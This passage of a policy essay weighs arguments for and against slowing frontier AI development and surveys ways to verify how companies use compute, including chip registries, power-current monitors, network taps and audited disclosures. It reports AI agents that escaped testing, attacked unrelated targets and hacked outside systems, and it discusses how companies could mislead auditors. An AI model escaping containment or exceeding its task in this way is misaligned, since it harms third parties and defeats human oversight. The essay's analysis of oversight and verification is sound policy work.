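Amodei now agrees that slowing down shouldn't wait, and gives two reasons for this change of mind in the September essay. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that the OpenAI agents that escaped in July attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

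Today's models can act on their own, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei's 2023 objection to a pause, that researchers had too little to learn from the models of the time, therefore no longer applies. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. The delay would also give the public time to debate how society should use AI.

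This is a good reason to value time now more than time in 2023. But it could also justify delaying limits further, because next year's models will presumably teach researchers more. AI Futures Project likewise thinks time is worth more once AI is smart enough to help with safety work. Someone who accepts this still has to decide how close to the danger to go to get better experiments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great, and believes that companies can build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but the passage specifies no finding that would change its mind, so this is a much looser commitment than a trigger. Amodei also runs Anthropic, which would lose a great deal from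 a halt.

Lifland disagrees mainly about how much a year or two can achieve. Even with AI doing much of the research, Lifland doesn't expect anyone to learn in that time how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, so the first job is to negotiate an agreement that can last. Larsen and Dean would likewise use the time gained from their cap to set up a more durable regime, such as the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

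Scher and colleagues are prepared for a halt lasting decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also doubt that AI will solve alignment for its developers. Early systems may not be capable enough, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to trust the systems' work, or find a way to get useful work out of systems they didn't trust.

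A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the first years achieve. Let q be the chance that development without limits ends in a disaster that costs 1,000, and let each year of limits cost 5. Limits that remove a share e of the risk are worth their cost C if

q × e × 1,000 > C.

Suppose everyone agrees that 20 years of limits would remove 80 per cent of the risk, but not how much of this the first two years would achieve:

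| Risk removed by the first 2 years | First 2 years worth it if q exceeds | Next 18 years worth it if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 13% |

Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. In the first row, someone with that estimate should want a short slowdown but not a long one. In the second row, they should want the long one too, unless their estimate is near the bottom of that range. People who agree on the risk from AI can therefore disagree about stopping its development. The calculation assumes that everyone obeys the limits, and that assumption matters more the longer the limits last.

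### Limits that apply when the danger is low

A limit that starts now will hold back some models that would have done no harm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. With a well-chosen trigger, development could continue at full speed until there was a reason to slow it. AI Futures Project admits that a fixed share of compute adds most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, and that this is the opposite of what the group wants.

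One reply, from KatjaGrace (2026) in *Live disagreements with people around me*, is that the harm from too much regulation is "minuscule" next to the harm from too little. KatjaGrace also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time by accident, because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology, and compares the worry to that of someone on fire refusing to have the flames put out for fear of never getting warm again. These are quickly written impressions, and they support a short pause better than a halt of decades, during which many people would die of diseases that AI might have cured.

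The objection also assumes that someone can tell when the danger is low. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 km/h isn't enough and the driver has to stop. Westover argues that even a driver who can see the edge shouldn't brake late, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. The brakes on AI would be laws, inspections and agreements that hardly anyone has tried, so Westover's argument applies even if tests for dangerous capabilities become very good. However, both comparisons assume that there is a cliff, which many opponents of limits doubt.

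Governments could also make the limits less rigid by loosening the compute shares if progress turned out slower than expected, or by raising the training limits in the international agreement. But to adjust a limit according to how capable or dangerous AI looks, officials need reliable indicators, and they face the same arguments about what the measurements mean as they would with a trigger.

Ending a limit may be harder than KatjaGrace suggests. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position, and prefers pacing because governments could speed up or slow down development as conditions changed. AI Futures Project shares part of this concern, warning that companies would accumulate a lot of compute that they weren't using to improve AI during a long international slowdown, and that progress could be extremely fast if the agreement then collapsed. Scher and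 colleagues would keep their proposed ban until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest waiting for a record of several years of solved alignment problems, an expert consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse, but leave the exact conditions open to debate.

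## The case against setting up such mechanisms

Many of the people who would have to agree to a slowdown don't want one. Some critics worry more about a government having the means to order a slowdown than about the slowdown itself.

Some of these objections apply only to slowing AI development, while others also apply to monitoring compute. If a slowdown would help China overtake the United States, that is a reason not to slow down, but it is not a reason to stop counting chips. If officials will abuse any power over AI companies, even counting chips may be a mistake, because they could use a registry to decide where to apply that power.

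### The White House Accord

The US administration opposed an AI slowdown in September 2026. Two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, President Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins. He called those who wanted a slowdown a negative force, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On 26 September he said the US would not be "putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he likened the warnings about AI to climate change, which he has called a hoax, and said the critics wanted to "stop our progress" because the country was leading China "by a lot". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Trump and his allies consider the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving.

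The comparison with a hoax does not account for the evidence, which by then included models from several companies breaking out of their test environments. The lead over China is a stronger reason, although a country with a large lead can also slow down at less risk.

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies building frontier models agreed to set up:

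1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
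4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements, though it leaves room for later laws. It provides for monitoring but sets no triggers. It does not limit how capable a model may become or how much compute a company may use to train it, and no audit result would require a company to stop a training run.

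The promise of outside audits is still more than some of the signatories had seemed willing to accept. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two weeks earlier Huang had said market forces made new laws unnecessary. Zuckerberg had argued that every lab already has the incentive to move at a safe pace, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm. Both men then signed the promise. The administration had made a similar move in June, when it ordered government reviews of powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the final order allowed 30 after the industry protested. These opponents have therefore resisted slowing down much more firmly than being monitored.

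News on the day of the signing weakened the argument from incentives. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The hacking harmed other companies, and a developer has less reason to be careful when others bear much of the damage. Liability should correct this, but only if the victims can prove what caused their losses.

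### Powers that spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, published that essay and a sequel about government power, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026).

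The sequel measures how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A halt ordered by presidential decree because a model might help terrorists has all three features. A trigger that Congress debates and writes into law avoids the third, and a duty to report incidents that have already happened has hardly any. Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary testing before release low on the scale and call export controls on chips a modest intervention.

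Opponents expect modest measures to grow. They argue that to keep anyone from obtaining dangerous capabilities, a government would have to restrict freely downloadable models, then license developers, then decide which research people may publish. They therefore ask supporters of controls to say where they would stop.

A compute rule can come to cover more developers even if everyone acts in good faith. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, reaching a given capability takes 3^5 = 243 times less compute after five years. To still catch that capability, a trigger at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23. Even if chips got no cheaper, a $100 million training run would then cost about $400,000, so a rule written for five companies would cover start-ups and universities.

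The history of such controls is mixed. The US government once used export controls to try to keep strong encryption from the public, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. By contrast, after a wave of dynamite bombings, the country accepted a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance.

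Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the government's recent designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recounts in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California found one such designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law. If officials will use a procurement rule against a company whose opinions they dislike, they might well use a power to halt training the same way.

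However, that happened without a pacing mechanism. The officials used powers they already had, and Winter and Bullock think some government oversight of such a powerful technology is inevitable. A uniform, published threshold would leave less room for favouritism than a judgement about "supply-chain risk". Congress could also let the threshold rise with the frontier so that it never covers start-ups, but the threshold would then no longer keep older capabilities from spreading.

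That answers only part of the objection, because even with a fixed threshold someone has to decide which company to inspect first, how long a review takes and whether a model has passed. An official could do a lot of damage through those decisions, and the existing powers would remain. The prediction about where controls lead is also partly confirmed by supporters of a halt, since the plan by Scher and colleagues already includes a ban on some research. This is close to the end point that Kapoor and Narayanan warn about.

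### Measures chosen too early

A government that agrees on triggers now has to choose them while knowing very little. Narayanan and Kapoor think rules based on advance risk assessments suit AI badly because it is so hard to tell what a system will do before people use it. Regulation also tends to lock in the categories in use when it is written. For example, a rule that separates fully automated decisions from all others gives companies no credit for inventing better forms of human oversight in between. A trigger based on training compute could also become outdated if most improvement in AI came to depend on something else.

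Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. In their view, forecasters have neither past cases to learn from, as car insurers do, nor a precise model to calculate from, as poker players do. They would therefore reject any break-even calculation that begins with the probability of needing a slowdown.

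They compare the danger of AI escaping human control to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further observations settled which. In their view, research may likewise show that the risk from uncontrolled AI is zero, so governments should fund that research before restricting anyone.

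Other opponents draw on experience with older technologies. Winter and Bullock report that the libertarian writer Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", in which the government would enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and do little else. People with this outlook think today's calls to prevent speculative harms from AI resemble those that led to the over-regulation of nuclear power. Musk supports a slowdown but shares some of the doubt about officials. Huamani quotes him saying that someone in government without deep technical knowledge would find it "quite difficult" to judge whether a company should release a model.

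A government will struggle to fix its triggers firmly, keep them up to date and keep officials' judgement out of them all at once. It could keep them up to date by giving each one an expiry date or by letting a technical office update them. But Kydland and Prescott argued that a rule only changes behaviour if officials can't easily set it aside, and a trigger that expires each year gives companies an annual chance to lobby for a weaker one. The June order shows how that may go, because the review period shrank by two thirds before anyone had used it. A technical office would know more than Congress, but letting it update the triggers would bring back the discretion that makes misuse possible.

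This objection is therefore strong against automatic restrictions, but much weaker against triggers that only start a review, since a badly chosen one would then lead to some weeks of unnecessary testing. It has almost no force against monitoring. The asteroid stopped being a worry because astronomers kept watching it, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies to collect evidence about how people use AI and how it fails.

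### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as an alternative to restrictions meant to keep a dangerous capability from spreading at all. A resilience policy prepares the places where the capability could do damage, on the assumption that it will spread.

Their main example is computer security. When worms first spread through the internet, teenagers could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders improved browsers and operating systems, repaired flaws faster and paid people to report new ones, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Later, programmers built tools that search software for flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download these tools, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

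The equivalent for biological weapons is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. Schools, hospitals and power grids would need the kind of AI-assisted security testing that technology companies already have.

Restrictions look fragile because they depend on one chokepoint. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of similar capabilities by a few months at most. A government that relied on restrictions alone would have no other protection if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models.

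The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted the sequel, thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies because, in Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, AI models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers didn't expect. A hospital can prepare for more attacks of a kind it knows about, but it can't do much to prepare for one that nobody has imagined.

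Resilience also works better against people who misuse AI than against AI that acts on its own. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discussed. They argued in part that a company would give a system important work only after it had proved reliable at less important work, so a system that took orders too literally or broke rules would fail early. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July had not gone through that process because they were still being tested. The incident considerably weakens this argument, although better-defended companies might have kept the agents out.

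The two have since made some allowance for being wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* defended the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" the trend breaks, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards this and provide early warning. In the organisation's first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. This is real evidence about open-ended research, but it describes the models of mid-2026 and may not hold for long.

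The best-known critics of restriction are building an indicator and have named a development that would change their minds. They have not said which measurement would show that it had happened, or what a government should do then. Agreeing on a trigger would settle both questions in advance. In their 2025 essay, they also ask policymakers to be better prepared to change course, and recommend early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. IFP makes similar recommendations.

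Measures to make society more resilient to AI conflict with some kinds of preparation. Barnett wants to keep chip production in a few places and thinks the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want open models, more competition and several rival regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their measures would make any future superintelligent system harder to control, and call the tension "inescapable". Where the two approaches don't conflict, a government can pursue both. Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries far more about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, described measures for societal resilience in *AI #173* (2026) as insufficient but obviously worth doing.

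### Costs and incumbents

Even Altman, who favours pacing, concedes that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". Altman thinks they are worth paying, but they could take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. To use invented numbers, if auditors, security and reporting cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a rival with $100 million would spend 20 per cent.

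Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions would concentrate the market in this way and create new dangers. If thousands of products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers would have the deep access to advanced models that safety work requires. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, raised a political objection to concentration in September. According to Huamani, he welcomed deliberate pacing and outside evaluators but insisted that "a handful of entities" must not control the process.

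Some industry proposals would invite established companies to use oversight to their own advantage. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund. Elon Musk would give competitors a week or two to examine each new model, on the grounds that they have an incentive to keep one another honest, but they also have an incentive to find fault with a newcomer.

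The suspicion that large companies want rules for their own benefit therefore has some basis. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called on the leading labs to slow down or pause in June, days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing proves little, because although a slowdown might protect a leader's position, a company about to sell shares would normally prefer to promise investors fast growth. The opponents have interests too. Huang, who told a conference audience to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), sells the chips that AI companies use.

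For monitoring, a high threshold meets most of the objection. If only the largest training runs count, start-ups and universities pay nothing, and the companies that do pay can afford it. But the exemption needs regular review. At the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI estimates, a company training with a twenty-fifth of the leaders' compute could reach today's frontier in about two years. A fixed threshold would then apply to it just as it became a serious competitor.

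The threshold is a weaker answer to the objection when applied to restrictions. A cap on research at the largest companies would help competition by letting smaller ones catch up, but the largest companies' customers would wait longer for better models. Those customers include hospitals and laboratories that have nothing to do with the danger.

### A promise in place of action

Preparing for a later decision can also become a way to avoid acting now. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this objection when they ask why governments have neglected resilience. They answer that resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and American government is bad at all of these. Drastic powers over AI companies look attractive because a president can use them alone, and because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. They found no concrete federal action by May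 2026 even on measures that both sides of the debate want, such as audits, transparency and legal protection for safety researchers.

Companies can use promises in a similar way. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds in its headline that nobody seems willing to actually slow the race. A developer that says it would accept limits if everyone else did can continue at full speed with a clear conscience as long as nobody else accepts them. The White House Accord shows how easily a first step can be taken for all that is needed. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and gave Trump the credit.

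Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, replies in *Import AI 468* by comparing the AI industry to a vehicle. Proposals like IFP's, he says, would add pedals and sensors, so that people could slow down or change course more easily in a crisis. This is a convincing argument that the mechanisms would make people more able to respond. But they won't prevent a disaster if the people in charge don't want to use them, and trust in them could lead developers to move faster.

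Whether a promise replaces action depends largely on what people have to do before the trigger is reached. IFP's plan would cost money and put government staff inside companies even if no one ever reached a threshold. Anthropic's statement that it would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely requires no action in the meantime. The accord falls between the two, since the companies have to find auditors and set up committees but can keep training regardless of what the auditors report. A company that makes a weak promise can still do more than it promised, as Anthropic did when it announced its training delay two months after signing the accord.

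## Can outsiders verify how AI companies use their computing power?

A company can announce that it is slowing down, but outsiders mostly have to take its word for it. They can check few of the claims that AI developers make in public. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims by 12 developers about their models' performance, safety and reliability. Chaudhury could directly verify 21 per cent of them using only what the developers had released alongside the claims.

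Claims about compute should be easier to check than most. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a group of independent scientists lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. The scientists are much less hopeful about verifying a model's inner workings, which even its developers struggle to do.

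According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm both that the compute they can see is doing what the company says and that the company isn't using compute they can't see. Chip records and data centre visits help mostly with finding hidden compute. Finding out what the visible chips are doing takes either special equipment or access to the company's own records.

### Counting and locating chips

Governments could start at the factory. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique number in a registry, then recording who holds it and auditing chips at random. An inspector wouldn't have to count every chip. If a share f of a company's registered chips is missing, and the inspector asks to see n of them chosen at random, the chance of discovering that something is wrong is

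1 − (1 − f)^n.

With 1 per cent missing, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance, whether the company owns 30,000 chips or a million.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives tracking chip shipments its top grade for readiness, meaning that it faces no technological hurdles. Governments still have to set it up, and IFP was still asking for an American registry in August 2026. A registry shows who should have which chips, but not what the chips are doing. It will also miss smuggled chips, as well as older ones unless suppliers can reconstruct where they sent them.

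Chips could also report their approximate location, so inspectors could make fewer visits. How far these reports could be trusted would depend on how well the secret key stored in each chip was protected. In mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware location features their lowest grade, which covers technology that has no working prototype or is not fully defined.

Developers rent many of their chips from cloud companies, which could report on their customers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one scheme in which a developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check the notification before providing the chips. Similarly, banks already have to check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. The Board considered the scheme technically feasible, though computer scientists were still discussing it at the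 time.

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, so it can calculate the most computing power the customer could have used for training on them. It doesn't necessarily know what the customer is computing. A developer might also rent chips in a country without reporting rules, or split a large job into pieces that look harmless. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could probably detect such splitting. Reports from data centre owners are less useful when the developer owns the data centres, as some of the largest do, because the developer is then reporting on itself.

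### Inspections and electricity

Inspectors can visit a data centre, check its chips against the registry and install cameras. Barnett and colleagues rate both periodic inspections and permanent monitoring as technically ready. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, already has something similar, a framework to assure others about its use of compute. Alvarez & Marsal, the consultancy that published *Verifying The Stack* (2026), helped design and set up the controlled environment that the framework relies on. It now wants outside oversight to become a standard part of such arrangements, and it tells readers to bear its own interest in mind.

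A site visit can confirm that the chips are there, but not how they were used the week before. Electricity meters can run continuously, and a sudden rise in consumption at a supposedly idle site would be hard to explain away. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions tamper-detecting power meters that companies could fit to existing chips, but warns that these meters can't show what the chips are computing.

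A recent experiment suggests that electricity measurements can reveal more than that. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external coil to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the most common kind of AI chip, while it was idle, training a model or running one (inference). Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work only (idling and inference), so that it would flag anything that looked different. This matters because inspectors can't collect examples of every way to cheat.

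The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When it monitored continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if monitors on 100,000 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour. They would need to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which is the pattern a large training run should produce anyway.

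The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work for comparison. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for nearly all the time the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. But a corrupt recording could make the monitor miss hidden training without raising any alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. The method is still at the research stage.

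### Evidence from inside the chip and the network

The newest AI chips include confidential computing, a feature that lets two parties combine their private data in a program they have both inspected, without showing each other the data. A developer could supply a secret model and an outside tester could supply secret questions, and both would learn only the score. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing would withstand every attack by a determined state.

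More ambitious chip designs could certify any fact about the work a chip does, or block forbidden work. The Board thinks it would take a few years to develop these chips and install enough of them. Barnett and colleagues also give them their lowest grade, but cite a forecast that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip had the feature, 90 per cent of the world's AI compute would have it after two years. The other 10 per cent would equal all the AI compute that existed at the start, which is enough to train a frontier model.

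Other researchers propose monitoring the cables between chips rather than the chips themselves. Chips that train a model together usually send one another large numerical updates, whereas chips serving customers mostly send out text. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices called network taps capture evidence of the traffic and commit the operator to a fixed record of it. Inspectors later choose part of that record at random and rerun the same computation on separate machines with no outside connection. If the declared model produced the recorded output, the results should match. Checking a small sample keeps the cost down, just as inspectors can sample chips instead of counting every one.

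In principle, a system like this could show that chips are running only approved models, which is far more than a power meter can show. It may still miss some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Most of that work is running the model, so the servers exchange less data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore argues that restricting communication between servers might not slow such training much, and that current prototypes would probably be ineffective.

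The engineering is far from finished. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers working on it, although *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 people attended a meeting on verification in May. Amodo Design, one of the hardware firms involved, graded 17 pieces of engineering that the network approach needs. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, Amodo found that most had not been started or were not on track.

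Even a finished system of this kind might be unable to enforce the chosen policy. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between showing that chips do no training and showing that their training stays within agreed limits. The first is probably easier and would be enough to enforce a complete pause. But most triggers and caps allow some training to continue, so enforcing them requires the second. If engineers finish only the easier tools, governments may be able to enforce a complete pause but not a partial limit.

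### Auditing a company's own records

Larsen and Dean's November 2026 proposal starts from bookkeeping instead. It sets out the steps a company would take to produce the verified disclosures of compute allocation that Lifland called for.

The company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used and who ran the job. For a research job, it would also keep the code and data, with links to any AI agent that started the job and any other jobs it started. Without those links, an auditor could lose track of work that AI systems hand to one another. For a job that runs a finished model, the log would record which model it was, how much text it processed and whether any of that text was later used for training.

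Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. The conversion rate can change the result a good deal. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 newer chips to serve customers. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 100,000 out of 300,000 units, or 33 per cent. If each counts as three, research takes only 25 per cent, even though the chips are doing the same work.

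The right conversion ratio isn't obvious either. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the same chips can deliver very different amounts of useful computing, depending on the software and the network around them. Larsen and Dean would require companies to publish their ratios, so that outsiders can at least see when one changes.

Companies also need a common rule for which compute to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project uses. When it appeared, the only other public guidelines its authors knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies that would themselves have to follow such rules.

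AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Capabilities work includes training better models, preparing data for them and experimenting with new algorithms. It also includes the company's own use of AI for these purposes, and any service to customers whose results the company later trains on. The company must also estimate how much of its compute was idle.

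Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with a made-up company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities work:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Service to customers that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
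| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work (the first two rows combined) falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers and only 7 to research that doesn't improve capabilities. A company could therefore make a drastic change like this without becoming mainly a safety laboratory.

These figures are shares of a company's total compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap at least as good as delaying the use of new models for AI research, and that cap is also a share. If a company cut its capabilities work from 66 per cent of its compute to a cap of 15 per cent, it would do as much of that work as before once its total compute had grown 4.4-fold. Auditors therefore have to verify the company's total compute as carefully as the amount used for capabilities work.

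A company might publish its compute figures every two weeks, explaining its method and estimating the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category was really used for capabilities work, the list would have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one misclassified project, though readers would still have to recognise it from a short description.

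Larsen and Dean want false reports to have consequences. They would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and later in financial reports or under a regulation with serious penalties. A chief executive who is liable for the figures has good reason to check them before the audit.

The quality of the check depends on the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies would involve. It distinguishes levels of assurance, since a brief document review supports much weaker conclusions than deep, continuing access. Auditors can also use the physical checks to look for hidden compute. If the registry lists 300,000 chips for a company and its log accounts for only 250,000, the company has to explain the difference.

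### What a 6 per cent error would mean

Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. Companies have little to gain from misreporting their figures when reporting is all that's required, but a cap would give them a strong motive to do so.

A company could misreport its compute by putting capabilities work in the wrong category or by leaving out compute that it uses through other firms. Even without lying outright, staff may learn to describe borderline projects favourably. A group of employees might also deceive their leadership, and a chief executive could then sign a false report in good faith.

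With extra measures, Larsen and Dean argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even when a company tries hard to mislead them. Their summary of the estimate doesn't name the whole of which this is a share, and the answer makes a large difference. Suppose a company reports that it is exactly at a 15 per cent cap:

| If the error is 6% of | True share could be as high as |
|---|---|
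| the reported capabilities compute | 15.9% |
| the compute reported as anything else | 20.1% |
| all the company's compute | 21% |

The last reading seems the most natural, because the disclosures express every category as a share of all compute, and it is also the safest for a regulator to assume. Under that reading, the company could be doing 40 per cent more capabilities work than the cap allows. To be sure the true share is below 15 per cent, the regulator would have to reject any report above 9 per cent, which would punish honest companies.

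Honest mistakes would at least partly cancel out over many reports, but a company that wants to cheat will push every doubtful case in the same direction.

An error of this size matters much less when checking a large change than when checking a tight limit. If a company reported a fall from 66 to 20 per cent, the true figure would be between 14 and 26 per cent, so outsiders could be confident that it had slowed down a great deal. The AI Futures Project's August option of allowing only 5 per cent for capabilities would be hard to verify, because the possible error would be larger than the limit. The audits are therefore better suited to the looser 15 per cent cap, which Larsen and Dean expect to provide roughly an extra year.

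The 6 per cent figure is an estimate for a proposed procedure, not a measurement from an audit. Larsen and Dean published their plan quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". A trial in which one team tries to mislead the auditors would give a much more reliable figure, and companies could run it before any cap exists.

### Safety research that improves capabilities

Honest entries in the log may be the hardest to interpret. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents and also makes the model a better product. To learn whether a certain kind of training makes models deceptive, researchers may have to train some models that way.

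Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This protects the cap, but such safety projects would have to compete with ordinary product development for the same 15 per cent, and a company under commercial pressure might well cut them first.

They concede that a precise definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use the other categories for work that greatly improves its models. Someone still has to judge what counts as a great improvement, and a result that looks harmless at first may become the basis of a much better model a few months later.

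This overlap between safety and capabilities work also makes it riskier to fix the shares of compute early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capabilities, safety and customers. Under the rules Gan tested, committing to fixed shares before anyone knew which safety methods would work did little harm, unless safety work also advanced capabilities.

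In Gan's model, if development at full speed carried a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on would reduce it to 51 per cent. The best of the tested rules that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works. If the numbers are roughly right, it is most valuable for auditors to verify that compute assigned to safety research is really used for it, but safety research is also the hardest use of compute to define.

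The publication rule in AI Futures Project's August proposal would avoid much of this problem. An auditor would only have to confirm that the company had published everything it ran on its safety share, which is closer to ordinary accounting than deciding what each experiment was for. The group would eventually extend publication to all AI research. Its *AI 2040* scenario does this as part of a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

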